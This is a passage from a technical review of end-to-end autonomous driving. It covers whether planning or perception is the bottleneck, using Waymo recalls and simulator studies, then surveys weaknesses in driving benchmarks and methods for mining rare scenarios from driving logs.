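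SemanticPlan can't show that planning is harder than perception across rare situations as a whole, because it excludes the situations where perception is most likely to fail. Gu and colleagues began with about 80 types of situation and removed those that were hard to simulate, especially ones that depend on appearance, like snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris.

### What Waymo's cars had detected

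Waymo's recall reports provide evidence from real roads, because some of them describe what the software had worked out before it made a mistake.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 is the most detailed case. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the report Waymo filed with NHTSA, cars would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing. The software would then determine that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and "reasoned that it should proceed". The feature was older, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

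The car had clearly detected the bus, since it yielded to it. But its software wrongly predicted that the bus was waiting for the car to clear the way, when it had stopped to let children off. Whether this counts as bad planning depends on whether "correct knowledge of the scene" includes other drivers' intentions. Waymo fixed the decision, so the new software no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. A wrong prediction should now do less harm.

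That fault probably wasn't the only cause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA said most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when the last cars received the fix. The fix may still have made a difference, because the period after it was much longer than the two months or so that the faulty release had been in wide use. But if the new software did correct the faulty priority, the later incidents must have had other causes, possibly including perception errors.

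In the flood recall case, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April 2026. According to the report to NHTSA, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". This is the clearest case of a car that had the relevant warning and did the wrong thing. However, a camera or laser scanner can detect the surface of water without measuring its depth, so the car may not have determined that the road was impassable. A planner should stop when the depth is uncertain, as a careful driver would.

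The cause of the November 2026 recall over manual traffic control is harder to determine. Rivers reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes trouble at junctions where a person directs traffic. The cars may have recognised the signal and then given priority to something else, as they did with school buses. They may have misread a later gesture as permission to go, or stopped for a different reason and never recognised the officer's signal. Each explanation would require a different fix.

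Waymo's recalls are also a poor sample of autonomous driving in general. Its cars use laser scanners, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, so they should miss fewer objects than a car that relies on cameras alone. Planning errors would then make up a larger share of their mistakes, even if Waymo's planner were as good as anyone's. Other recalls are less clearly due to planning. In the first construction-zone recall, Waymo told NHTSA that the cause was a wrong priority "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, and the earlier recall over chains and gates may have involved objects that the software missed or misjudged.

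### Removing perception errors in the same simulator

The nuPlan comparisons don't show how much worse the same planners would do with real perception. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) measured this directly for two systems, VAD and PLUTO. VAD, which Tang and colleagues also tested, has its own learned camera-based perception, while PLUTO normally receives the true positions of objects and lanes. The researchers swapped the two planners' inputs and tested all four combinations on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

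| | Learned perception | True scene |
|---|---|---|
| VAD's planner | 44.3 | 48.8 |
| PLUTO's planner | 61.4 | 64.7 |

Perfect information raised the score by three to five points, and the better planner raised it by 16 or 17. The researchers then improved VAD's planner without replacing its perception or overall design. They made it predict positions directly instead of predicting each step as a movement from the previous point. They also gave planning errors more weight in training and made the planner ignore objects and lanes that the perception module detected with low confidence. These changes raised the score from 44.3 to 56.4, nearly three times the gain from giving the original planner the true scene.

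How a planner received the scene also mattered more than whether the information was perfect. Two simple planners with the same type of network and training objective both received a true picture of the road from above. One got it as a colour image and scored 51.1, while the other got it as 38 black-and-white layers and scored 41.3. Cutting long lanes down to the part near the car raised another planner's score from 37.8 to 58.8, because the network had been getting too few points there.

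This is strong evidence that perception wasn't the main problem for VAD. But all these planners are weak for a benchmark where several sensor-based systems score above 80. Accurate positions can't help a planner much if it uses them badly, and they might help a better planner more.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a much stronger sensor-based model, TFv6, to imitate a rule-based driver that has access to the simulator's true data. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a learned planner that, like that driver, receives the true scene. Both models were tested on the same three sets of routes, so their results can be compared. The last row shows PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver written to handle the scenarios in these tests.

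| | Bench2Drive, 150 m routes | Longest6 v2, 1.5–2 km routes | Town13, 12 km routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 (cameras, lidar and radar) | 95.2 | 62 | 4.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 (true scene, learned) | 92.4 | 74.7 | 13.4 |
| PDM-Lite (true scene, rules) | 97.0 | 73 | about 60 |

On the short routes, TFv6 did slightly better than PlanT 2.0, even though PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object. Good training can evidently make up for imperfect perception there. But an infraction near the end of a short route lowers the driving score only a little. TFv6 completed 87% of the short routes without a serious infraction, compared with 97% for the rule-based driver it learned from.

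Longest6 provides the best evidence against the claim that planning is the bottleneck. Its routes are longer but contain simpler situations, and PlanT 2.0 did as well on them as the hand-written rules. If learned planning were the main problem there, PlanT 2.0 should have done worse than the rules. TFv6 trailed both by more than ten points. Adding either lidar or radar to a smaller, camera-only version of TFv6 raised its score from 43 to 52, although the lidar result varied much more between training runs than the radar result. PlanT 2.0 and TFv6 also differ in their training data and design, so perception may not explain the whole gap between them.

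The Town13 results show the opposite. For the scores in the table, neither learned model had trained in that town, and each route contains about a hundred difficult situations. Access to the true scene seems to add about nine points, but even with it, PlanT 2.0 scored more than 45 points below the rule-based planner. Its score rose to 28.6 when its training data included the town, so part of the problem was generalising to new streets. The rules also had an advantage because engineers wrote them with these types of situation in mind. The comparison still shows that accurate information made a much better plan possible than the one the learned planner found.

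Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between TFv6 and the driver it imitated to the limits of behaviour cloning, such as compounding errors. This explanation is plausible and fits the results on ordinary turns, but they didn't test it separately.

### Assigning causes to failures

A count of real crashes by cause would be more useful than any of these benchmarks, but the result would depend on the rules for assigning causes. For example, the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 could be counted as a failure of perception or of planning. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software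 discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a marked crossing.

Someone who records the first component to go wrong would blame perception. Someone who asks whether the car had enough information to slow down would probably blame planning, because the car had detected an object in the road several seconds before the crash. The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. All three answers are defensible, but a table of crash causes would list only one. The crash is too old to reveal much about today's software, but the same problem affects any count of recent crashes by cause.

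Companies that test autonomous cars in California have had to tell the DMV why automated driving was switched off, and researchers have used these reports to study the causes. But each company describes the causes in its own words, so the same late reaction to a pedestrian could be recorded as a prediction error by one company and a planning error by another. A takeover also happens before anyone knows what the car would have done next, so some of the reported failures might not have led to any harm.

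Even when a planner has accurate information about the scene, a low score doesn't always mean it planned badly. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 ordinary nuPlan scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60, and in at least 28 of them the planner wasn't to blame. In 13 scenes, the simulator had started the car off the road or too close to an obstacle, and in seven an object had suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. Only 13 were basic planner failures, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The other ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles, often because the simulated pedestrians and vehicles couldn't react to the car.

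Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by changing one thing and running the scene again. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by a few degrees at junctions, and *Bench2Drive-Plan* swapped inputs. This is much harder to do for a crash on a public road.

### Where perception ends and planning begins

All these tests assume that knowing the scene and deciding what to do are separate steps, but a closed lane shows how hard they are to separate. A perception module might report forty cones at their correct positions and leave the planner to infer that the lane is closed, or it might report the closure itself. If the system misses the closure and the car drives between the cones, the mistake is a planning error in the first design and a perception error in the second.

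Gerstenecker and colleagues tested the planner PlanT 2.0 on three variations of a simulated roadworks scene, giving it the true position of each object. When they moved the roadworks from the planner's lane to the opposite lane or the side of the road, it still swerved as if its lane were blocked. When they removed the cones but left the construction sign blocking the lane, it planned a path straight into the sign. It had learned to swerve whenever its input included a row of cones, probably because the roadworks in its training data all looked alike. This counts as a planning failure in every benchmark that supplies true positions, but it is just as natural to say that the planner misinterpreted the scene.

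The best plan also depends on how good perception is. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, can safely pass close to another car because it has that car's exact speed and position. It also brakes for pedestrians whom a camera couldn't detect, so a network that learns from it gets examples of braking for no visible reason. Nguyen and colleagues changed PDM-Lite so that it reacted only to what the network's sensors could pick up, left more room at junctions, and slowed down at night and in heavy rain. With the same network, sensors and amount of training data, the older TFv5 model's score on Longest6 rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The new demonstrations helped because they taught the network to plan in a way that suited its imperfect perception.

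The "true scene" is also incomplete. *Bench2Drive-Plan* added a front camera image to five planners that already had accurate object positions. In CARLA, four got slightly worse. On NAVSIM, which uses real images, three improved, one by almost seven points out of 100. Real images may contain useful cues that a list of boxes leaves out, such as brake lights. A planner that fails with perfect boxes may therefore be missing information that a human driver would have used.

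Planning and perception are hardest to separate in a single network that turns images into a path. Researchers can replace VAD's internal list of objects and lanes with ground truth, but a network that goes straight from camera images to steering has no such list. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, which could help show where an error began, but the path often doesn't match the reasoning. In one example from Wagner and colleagues, the written plan is to slow down and steer left because part of the lane is closed, while the path goes straight on at the same speed. Across the models they tested, at least one written action didn't match the path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, and the written version was usually better.

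This case may not show that planning is the bottleneck, even though the model recognises the closure and still drives badly. Wagner and colleagues also found that replacing the model's written reasoning with nonsense changed the paths only a little. The text and the path may therefore come from partly separate processes in the network, and the process that produced the path may never have used the fact that the lane was closed.

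### Which systems the claim fits

The evidence that planning is the bottleneck is strongest for learned planners in unusual situations. They did badly on interPlan and Town13 even when researchers had removed nearly all perception errors, and other planners did better with the same information. For a well-trained model on long but simple routes, perception still seems to be a serious limit. Better sensors would therefore probably become more valuable to a team that had greatly improved its planner.

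Waymo's school-bus and flood recalls show that a car can detect what matters and still respond badly. We can't tell how often that happens compared with missed objects, because Waymo doesn't publish causes for all its failures. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, so TFv6's gain from radar suggests that perception may cause more of their mistakes. The evidence is weak because TFv6 was trained on 73 hours of simulated driving, whereas Tesla has a fleet of over a million cars. Tesla could test this by reconstructing scenes in which drivers took over, giving its planner the correct positions of objects, and checking whether it still made the same mistake.

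## How driving tests can hide failures

On nuPlan, the planner with the best open-loop score sometimes drove off the road when it had control of the car. A policy's rank can therefore depend as much on the test as on how well it drives. The tests researchers most often use to compare end-to-end models all have known weaknesses, several of which make failures in rare situations hard to see.

### Distance from the recorded path

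Average displacement error is the average distance between a plan's waypoints and the recorded car's positions at the same times. The 2.6-metre gap in the Waymo training example was an average displacement error. The measure counts any difference from what the recorded driver did as error.

Suppose a mattress is lying in the middle lane of a three-lane road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, and the recorded driver moved into the left lane to avoid it. A plan that moves into the right lane in the same way, and just as safely, ends up 7 metres from the recorded path. A plan that goes straight over the mattress ends up only 3.5 metres from that path. Its error is half that of the safe plan all the way along, because the error is calculated only from the distance to the recorded path, not from whether the car hits the mattress.

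### High scores without cameras

In 2023, researchers commonly measured this error on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. That year, Zhai, Feng and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a small network could do well on the dataset without images. The network received only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a route command. Its three-second plans had an average error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, which both used cameras.

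The route command revealed part of the path the network had to predict, because it was derived from that path. The command was "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds. Adding it lowered the error from 0.35 metres to 0.29. The camera-based models also received the command.

The network's plans led to a collision slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is two or three cases in 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It marked obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, and it counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although no driver had hit anything.

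In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions as well and still got an error of 0.35 metres. UniAD's error was 0.46 metres when they gave its planner the car's speed and acceleration. When they fed VAD blank images, its perception module detected nothing, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. A version of VAD that had working cameras, but whose planner did not receive the car's motion as an input, had an error of 0.72 metres.

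Nearly three-quarters of nuScenes is straight driving, so the shortcut of continuing the car's current motion usually works there.

Adding a second measure didn't solve the problem, because a model can improve on one measure while getting worse at something nobody measures. UniAD's final optimisation step, which pushes the planned path away from occupied ground, lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%. But Li and colleagues found that the same step raised the rate at which plans crossed the edge of the road from 1.7% to 7.8%.

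### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that replaces the comparison with a short simulation. The model receives sensor data from one real moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then moves a virtual car along the plan, while all the other road users move as they did in the recording. The result is the PDM Score, named after the family of planners that includes PDM-Closed:

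$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely cover.
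- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever so close to something that it would soon hit it by keeping the same speed and heading.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within set limits.

A smooth, safe plan scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 92 out of 100, if it covers 80% of the distance that PDM-Closed does. Passing the mattress on either side would now score equally well, provided the mattress was labeled as an object in the data. However, the formula penalizes excessive caution only lightly. A car that stays stopped on a clear road makes no progress but can still score 7/12, or 58.

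The team also filtered out easy scenes. On the unfiltered data, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79. The filter removed every scene in which that car scored above 80, and the car averaged 22 on the rest. It also removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80, because many of those contained labelling errors.

The second version of NAVSIM adds four terms. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula as

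$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TL} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

Driving in the wrong direction or running a red light now lowers the whole score, while lane keeping and an extended comfort check count toward the average. A plan loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) describes two stages of scoring in the harder part of the benchmark. The model plans first from the original scene and then from altered starting states, using images that software has reconstructed for the new viewpoint. The second stage partly measures the ability to recover, which recordings of good driving don't teach.

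### Almost level with the human driver

Leading models have nearly reached the human score on the first version. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for the best DrivoR model, against 94.8 for the human drivers. But the model and the humans lost points for different reasons. The human drivers caused no collisions and never left the road. They lost points almost entirely because they covered less ground than PDM-Closed would have, which gave them a progress score of 87.5.

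DrivoR scored 91.6 for progress, 99.1 for avoiding collisions and 99.2 for staying on the road. The test has about 12,000 scenes, so DrivoR collided in at least a hundred and left the road in about a hundred. It made up most of the lost points by driving further in the other scenes. The human record is clean partly because the test's filter removed any scene where the recorded path scored badly. Still, the 0.2-point gap between DrivoR and the human record poorly reflects the difference between a hundred crashes and none. A released version of DrivoR also failed many of the ordinary turns in the *LaWanle* study.

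The harder part of the second version leaves much more room for improvement. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), six models score between 23 and 38 on it, though some models with larger vision networks score higher. One of the six, LTFv6, had a collision score of 96.6 from the original starting states and 79.9 from the altered ones.

NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop results better than displacement error does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested on both NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The two benchmarks' rankings of eight models had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate set of seven models, displacement error had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score.

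However, those eight models range from UniAD to much newer designs and are fairly easy to tell apart. The three with the highest NAVSIM scores, between 91.6 and 93.5, scored 67, 89 and 83 on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive, which scored 67, had the best marks of all eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues suggest that it lost points in closed loop for driving too slowly. This is doubtful, because they also write that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores counts slow driving separately.

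### Three rated paths

Scoring a plan with NAVSIM requires data on where every object is and how it moves. Xu and colleagues argue that this requirement is impractical in many long-tail scenes, such as one with a flock of birds on the road. NAVSIM also gives a score of zero to any plan that leaves the road, even if a careful driver would have done so to avoid a crash. For Waymo's long-tail dataset, Xu and colleagues designed the Rater Feedback Score, which relies on human judgement instead.

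Raters find the moment in each scene when the car has to make an important decision. A model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three different ones to score from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a safety problem, a broken traffic law or a late reaction, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. At least one of the three has to be acceptable, with a score of 6 or more.

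The score then measures how close a model's plan comes to these paths 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated path has a rectangular "trust region" around it. At 3 seconds, the region extends 1 metre to either side and 4 metres forwards and backwards. At 5 seconds, it extends 1.8 metres to either side and 7.2 metres forwards and backwards. These limits apply at 11 metres per second (about 25 miles per hour) or faster, and shrink gradually at lower speeds, to half their size below 1.4 metres per second.

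A plan inside the region gets the full rating $s$ of that path. Outside it, the score falls off steeply:

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from the rated path, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the limits of the region in those directions. Only the worse of the two ratios counts. The plan's score is based on its best result from the three paths, the results at 3 and 5 seconds are averaged, and any score below 4 is raised to 4.

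For example, after 3 seconds at high speed, a plan might be 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, with the other two paths too far away to affect the score. The ratio is 1.5, so the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2, at that point. If it is still 1.5 metres off at 5 seconds, it is back inside the wider region and scores 10, for a final score of 6.6. If the gap has grown to 2.5 metres by then, the plan scores about 4.1, and the average is 3.6, which the floor raises to 4.

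The scoring floor of 4 makes dangerous plans hard to detect. A plan that would hit a pedestrian gets 4, but so does a harmless plan that matches none of the three rated paths. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a plan got 4 because it ran between a path that kept to the lane and another that changed lanes. Averaging also hides failures. The test set has 1,505 scenes, so each plan that scores 4 instead of 8 lowers a model's average by less than 0.003.

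That matters because the best models have similar scores. Among the 2025 submissions with published reports, scores ranged from 7.54 to 7.99. Poutine, which was trained on the score itself, had the highest. In June 2026, a planner called VMA had a reported score of 8.06, a new best. If about 28 of its plans dropped from 8 to 4, VMA would lose its lead over Poutine.

Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the rater score and displacement error across 19 submissions. WayNet had one of the smallest errors but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM ranked near the top on rater score with a larger error than many. They take this as evidence that the rater score is needed. The results show that the two metrics measure different things, but not which is better at finding dangerous plans.

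### Does displacement measure danger?

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues, who developed VMA, took 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset and showed annotators a model's plan beside the path the car had actually taken. The annotators decided whether the plan added any new threat. The team then sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook. AI models proposed and checked the types, and people reviewed the results.

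| | Average displacement error | Plans that added any threat | Plans that added a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The model with the smallest displacement error added threats most often. Among the tenth of plans that raters scored highest, 40% still added a threat. Displacement error was more useful within a single model, where larger errors tended to go with more threats, especially errors measured further ahead.

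The 65% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because annotators were told to mark every plausible risk, including ones that might arise later, and the risk types include low-quality driving as well as danger. The collision column is probably the better guide to serious failures. The risks were also hard to judge. Three of the researchers agreed with each other fairly well, but annotators from outside the project were less consistent. The study also used the team's own reconstruction of Poutine, because its developers had not released the original. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for a second careful human driver, whose path would also differ from the recorded one.

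Sun and colleagues also argue that a good test should identify the same scenes as difficult for every planner. The scenes with added threats overlapped by 73% between Poutine and RAP, compared with 25% for each model's worst tenth by rater score. This comparison favors the threat measure, because its sets each cover more than half the scenes and would overlap a lot anyway. When the team used rater score or displacement error to select about half the scenes, the overlap was similar.

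### When the test steers the car

These tests are all open-loop or close to it. Even in NAVSIM's second version, the model makes one plan from each start and never has to revise it, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfortably Stuck*. They mainly studied Bench2Drive, where the policy does drive, and found that the test software did part of the driving.

Bench2Drive supplies a controller that turns a model's waypoints into steering. It also calculates the angle towards the next point on the route. If that angle is smaller than the one the model's waypoints call for, the controller uses the route angle instead. In some scenarios it did so more than half the time. This switch can correct a model's drift before the errors compound, but can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

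A second fault worked against the models. During training, the route point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car. In the test, it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 for VAD, so the models received inputs unlike those they had learned from. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the two faults in turn and measured the driving score, out of 100, on a set of ten routes:

| | Standard test | Model does its own steering | Route points also corrected |
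|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

The last row shows a car that drives at 5 metres per second towards the next route point and ignores everything else. It scored within five points of two of the best-known end-to-end models. These scores are imprecise because they come from only ten routes, and UniAD's drop looks smaller on the full set of 220. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 on the full set, against a published 45.8, while VAD scored 46.2, against a published 42.4. The corrections still reverse the order of the two models. Of the eight models in the study, only UniAD and VAD used the faulty controller.

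Bench2Drive's original comfort score could give a high rating to a policy that had learned to stay stopped. The score was the share of one-second segments of a drive that counted as comfortable. Mistakes in the code, such as mixing up degrees and radians, made nearly all real driving count as uncomfortable, while a stationary car passed every second. Across the eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. VAD, which was stationary 48% of the time, came first for comfort, and SparseDriveV2, which was stationary 7% of the time, came last. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the code and scored comfort by distance travelled, SparseDriveV2 overtook VAD and the correlation with standing still disappeared.

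### Rare situations that everyone has practised

Even a closed-loop test without such faults can rely on types of rare situation that the model has already seen in training. Bench2Drive's 220 routes cover 44 types of scripted situation, and its training data covers the same 44 types, so a model can pass by learning the scripts. PlanT 2.0 swerved for cones on the other side of the road, probably because it had learned the script for roadworks. Simulated traffic can also hide a planner's mistakes. Sun and colleagues note that a planner can speed up when it should give way and still avoid a collision, because the other vehicles yield.

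Developers also adjust their models to the tests they use. In the *LaWanle* study, for example, models did much better on the simulator their developers had used than on the others. This can happen without cheating, because a team that tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score will partly select for quirks of the simulator. Results from a test the developers have never used are better evidence. Repeated runs also help, because the same model's score on Bench2Drive can vary by about five points between runs.

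### A test for closed lanes

A test that could reveal failures like Waymo's would need to put the policy in control well before the first construction sign and let it drive until it had passed the closure or stopped somewhere safe. The layouts would have to differ from those in training, with cones in other lanes, missing signs, leftover paint and traffic that doesn't always make room. Repeating each drive from several slightly different starting positions would help show whether a pass was luck.

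It would also need many more closures than current benchmarks contain. Bench2Drive has five routes for each type of situation. A policy that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five about once in twenty attempts, so five passes can't rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 5% failure rate at the same confidence level takes 59 passes in a row.

The results should include a separate count of the times the car entered a closed lane, because good scores for comfort and progress can hide those entries in an average. Unnecessary stops need their own count too, or a policy could pass by never moving. An easy way to check the test itself is to run a few trivial policies, such as one with no cameras and one that never moves. If either scores close to the leading models, the score isn't measuring much of what matters.

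No widely used benchmark yet lets a policy drive through real rare situations. Waymo's dataset contains real long-tail scenes, but Xu and colleagues kept the test open-loop because realistic sensor simulation would have taken too much computing power. Bench2Drive lets the policy drive, but only through situations that its designers anticipated and scripted.

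## Scenario mining: finding rare situations in driving logs

The rare scenes in Waymo's dataset come from millions of miles of recorded driving, nearly all of it uneventful. Developers call the search for such scenes scenario mining, and they use the results to train or test a policy. A good search could be very valuable, since about two thousand well-chosen examples in Zheng and colleagues' experiment improved one weak spot as much as millions of ordinary ones might have. Yet *Lao Siji* (2026) describes data curation as far less explored than driving-model architecture.

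### From 6.4 million miles to about 2,000

Xu and colleagues started from logs that Waymo's software had labelled with each object's position and track, the map, and the predicted movements of other road users. A computer can check rules against these labels without anyone watching the video. They sorted the logs into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, a hand-picked group called "Spotlight", and everything else.

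Most categories have written criteria. Xu and colleagues list three for construction zones:

- the driving route changes because construction has closed a road;
- people in uniform are directing traffic;
- construction has left the road surface in an abnormal state.

Rules work badly for objects that the labels don't name. For the Spotlight group, the team used Google's Gemini, a model that handles both images and text, to search the database for particular unusual objects. People then reviewed the results and removed the scenes that weren't long-tail.

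Xu and colleagues counted how many miles of one recent set of logs remained after each stage of filtering. Out of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic steps selected 6,888, or 0.1%. Reviewers kept about 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Someone reviewing the raw logs would have to watch about 3,000 miles of driving for each mile worth keeping, compared with a little over three miles after the automatic steps.

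The 0.03% counts only the scenarios that the rules found and the reviewers accepted, so the true share depends on how many the rules missed. For example, the first construction criterion requires a change of route, so it would miss a car that drives between two cones and continues along its planned route. The rules could therefore miss this mistake, which Waymo's cars made on freeways, unless a uniformed worker or a torn-up surface was in view.

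### Triggers in the car

Waymo can search logs it has already stored, but a company with a million customer cars has to decide what to save. The simplest way is to save data when something the car already measures, such as deceleration, crosses a threshold. Checking for hard braking takes almost no compute and catches many near misses, but it also catches many drivers who noticed a red light late. It misses mistakes that the car makes smoothly, such as gliding into an empty closed lane, which may involve no braking.

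A driver's decision to take over is a better sign that the policy went wrong. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used recordings from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that run an end-to-end model under human supervision. The cars save the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, which gave the team 11,162 usable clips. About 36% of the takeovers were over navigation, 34% over lane changes and 22% over avoiding obstacles, so few seem to have involved exotic hazards. Saving clips at takeovers therefore finds situations that this particular policy handles badly, whether or not they are rare.

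Takeovers still need filtering. *DRARL* (2025) separates out casual ones and those with causes unrelated to the driving policy. In simulation, researchers can replace the human driver with a program that takes over according to a fixed standard. *TakeAD* (2025) runs the rule-based driver PDM-Lite alongside the policy and gives PDM-Lite control for two seconds when a trigger fires. One trigger in *RoG-DAgger* (2026) is a prediction that the car will hit something within a second even under emergency braking. Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so they can't provide human takeovers of this kind.

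### Uncertainty and difficulty scores

Developers can also look for scenes where the model is uncertain or likely to be wrong. *ActiveAD* (2024) lists several measures of this, including inconsistent predictions, high estimated loss and high entropy. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options. If a planner assigns a 50% probability to passing an obstacle on the left and 50% to passing it on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

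Neither number measures whether the plan is good. A network may be uncertain which side of a mattress to pass on when both are equally safe, and that uncertainty is harmless. A network that has learned to follow painted lines may be completely confident in a plan that takes it into a closed lane. Selecting only the most uncertain clips can also produce many recordings of the same confusing junction, so some methods select for variety instead.

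*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that Waymo researchers trained to predict whether a planner would get into trouble in a recorded scene. Waymo routinely tests unfinished planners by letting them drive through recorded scenes in simulation, so it already knew which scenes had led to collisions or near misses. The researchers turned each scene into two pictures from above, one showing the car's path and the other showing the road and the surrounding traffic. They then compressed the pictures into a list of numbers, which the network used to make its prediction. The training set had 5,600 scenes with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without.

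The network gives every scene a score between 0 and 1, and only about 0.5% of scenes score above 0.85. Computing a score takes much less computation than simulating the scene again. Because the failures came from several planners in different places, the score also worked for a new planner that hadn't contributed any. Its weakness is how the labels define trouble. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without any reported collisions, so a score like this might have rated some of those scenes as easy. Adding traffic violations to the labels, as Bronstein and colleagues suggest, would help.

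### Searching by description

Ideally, an engineer who learns of a new kind of failure could type a sentence and get back every similar clip. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026) tests this kind of search with 10,000 written queries and 1,000 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. Each recording lasts 15 to 20 seconds.

Their best method, RefProg, uses perception software to track every object in the recording. Separately, a language model turns the query into a short program built from predefined functions such as "turning", "changing lanes" and "near". The program then searches the tracks and keeps those that match. For a query about a jaywalking pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle ahead, it looks for a vehicle in front of the car and a pedestrian who crosses that vehicle's path away from a crosswalk.

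Small errors in the program change what it finds. One program for "car following bicyclist" looked for a moving car behind a moving bicycle in the same lane, so it also matched cars and bicycles travelling in opposite directions. Language models also often confused which object was in front of the other. Davidson and colleagues spent 200 hours checking and correcting the programs behind the benchmark.

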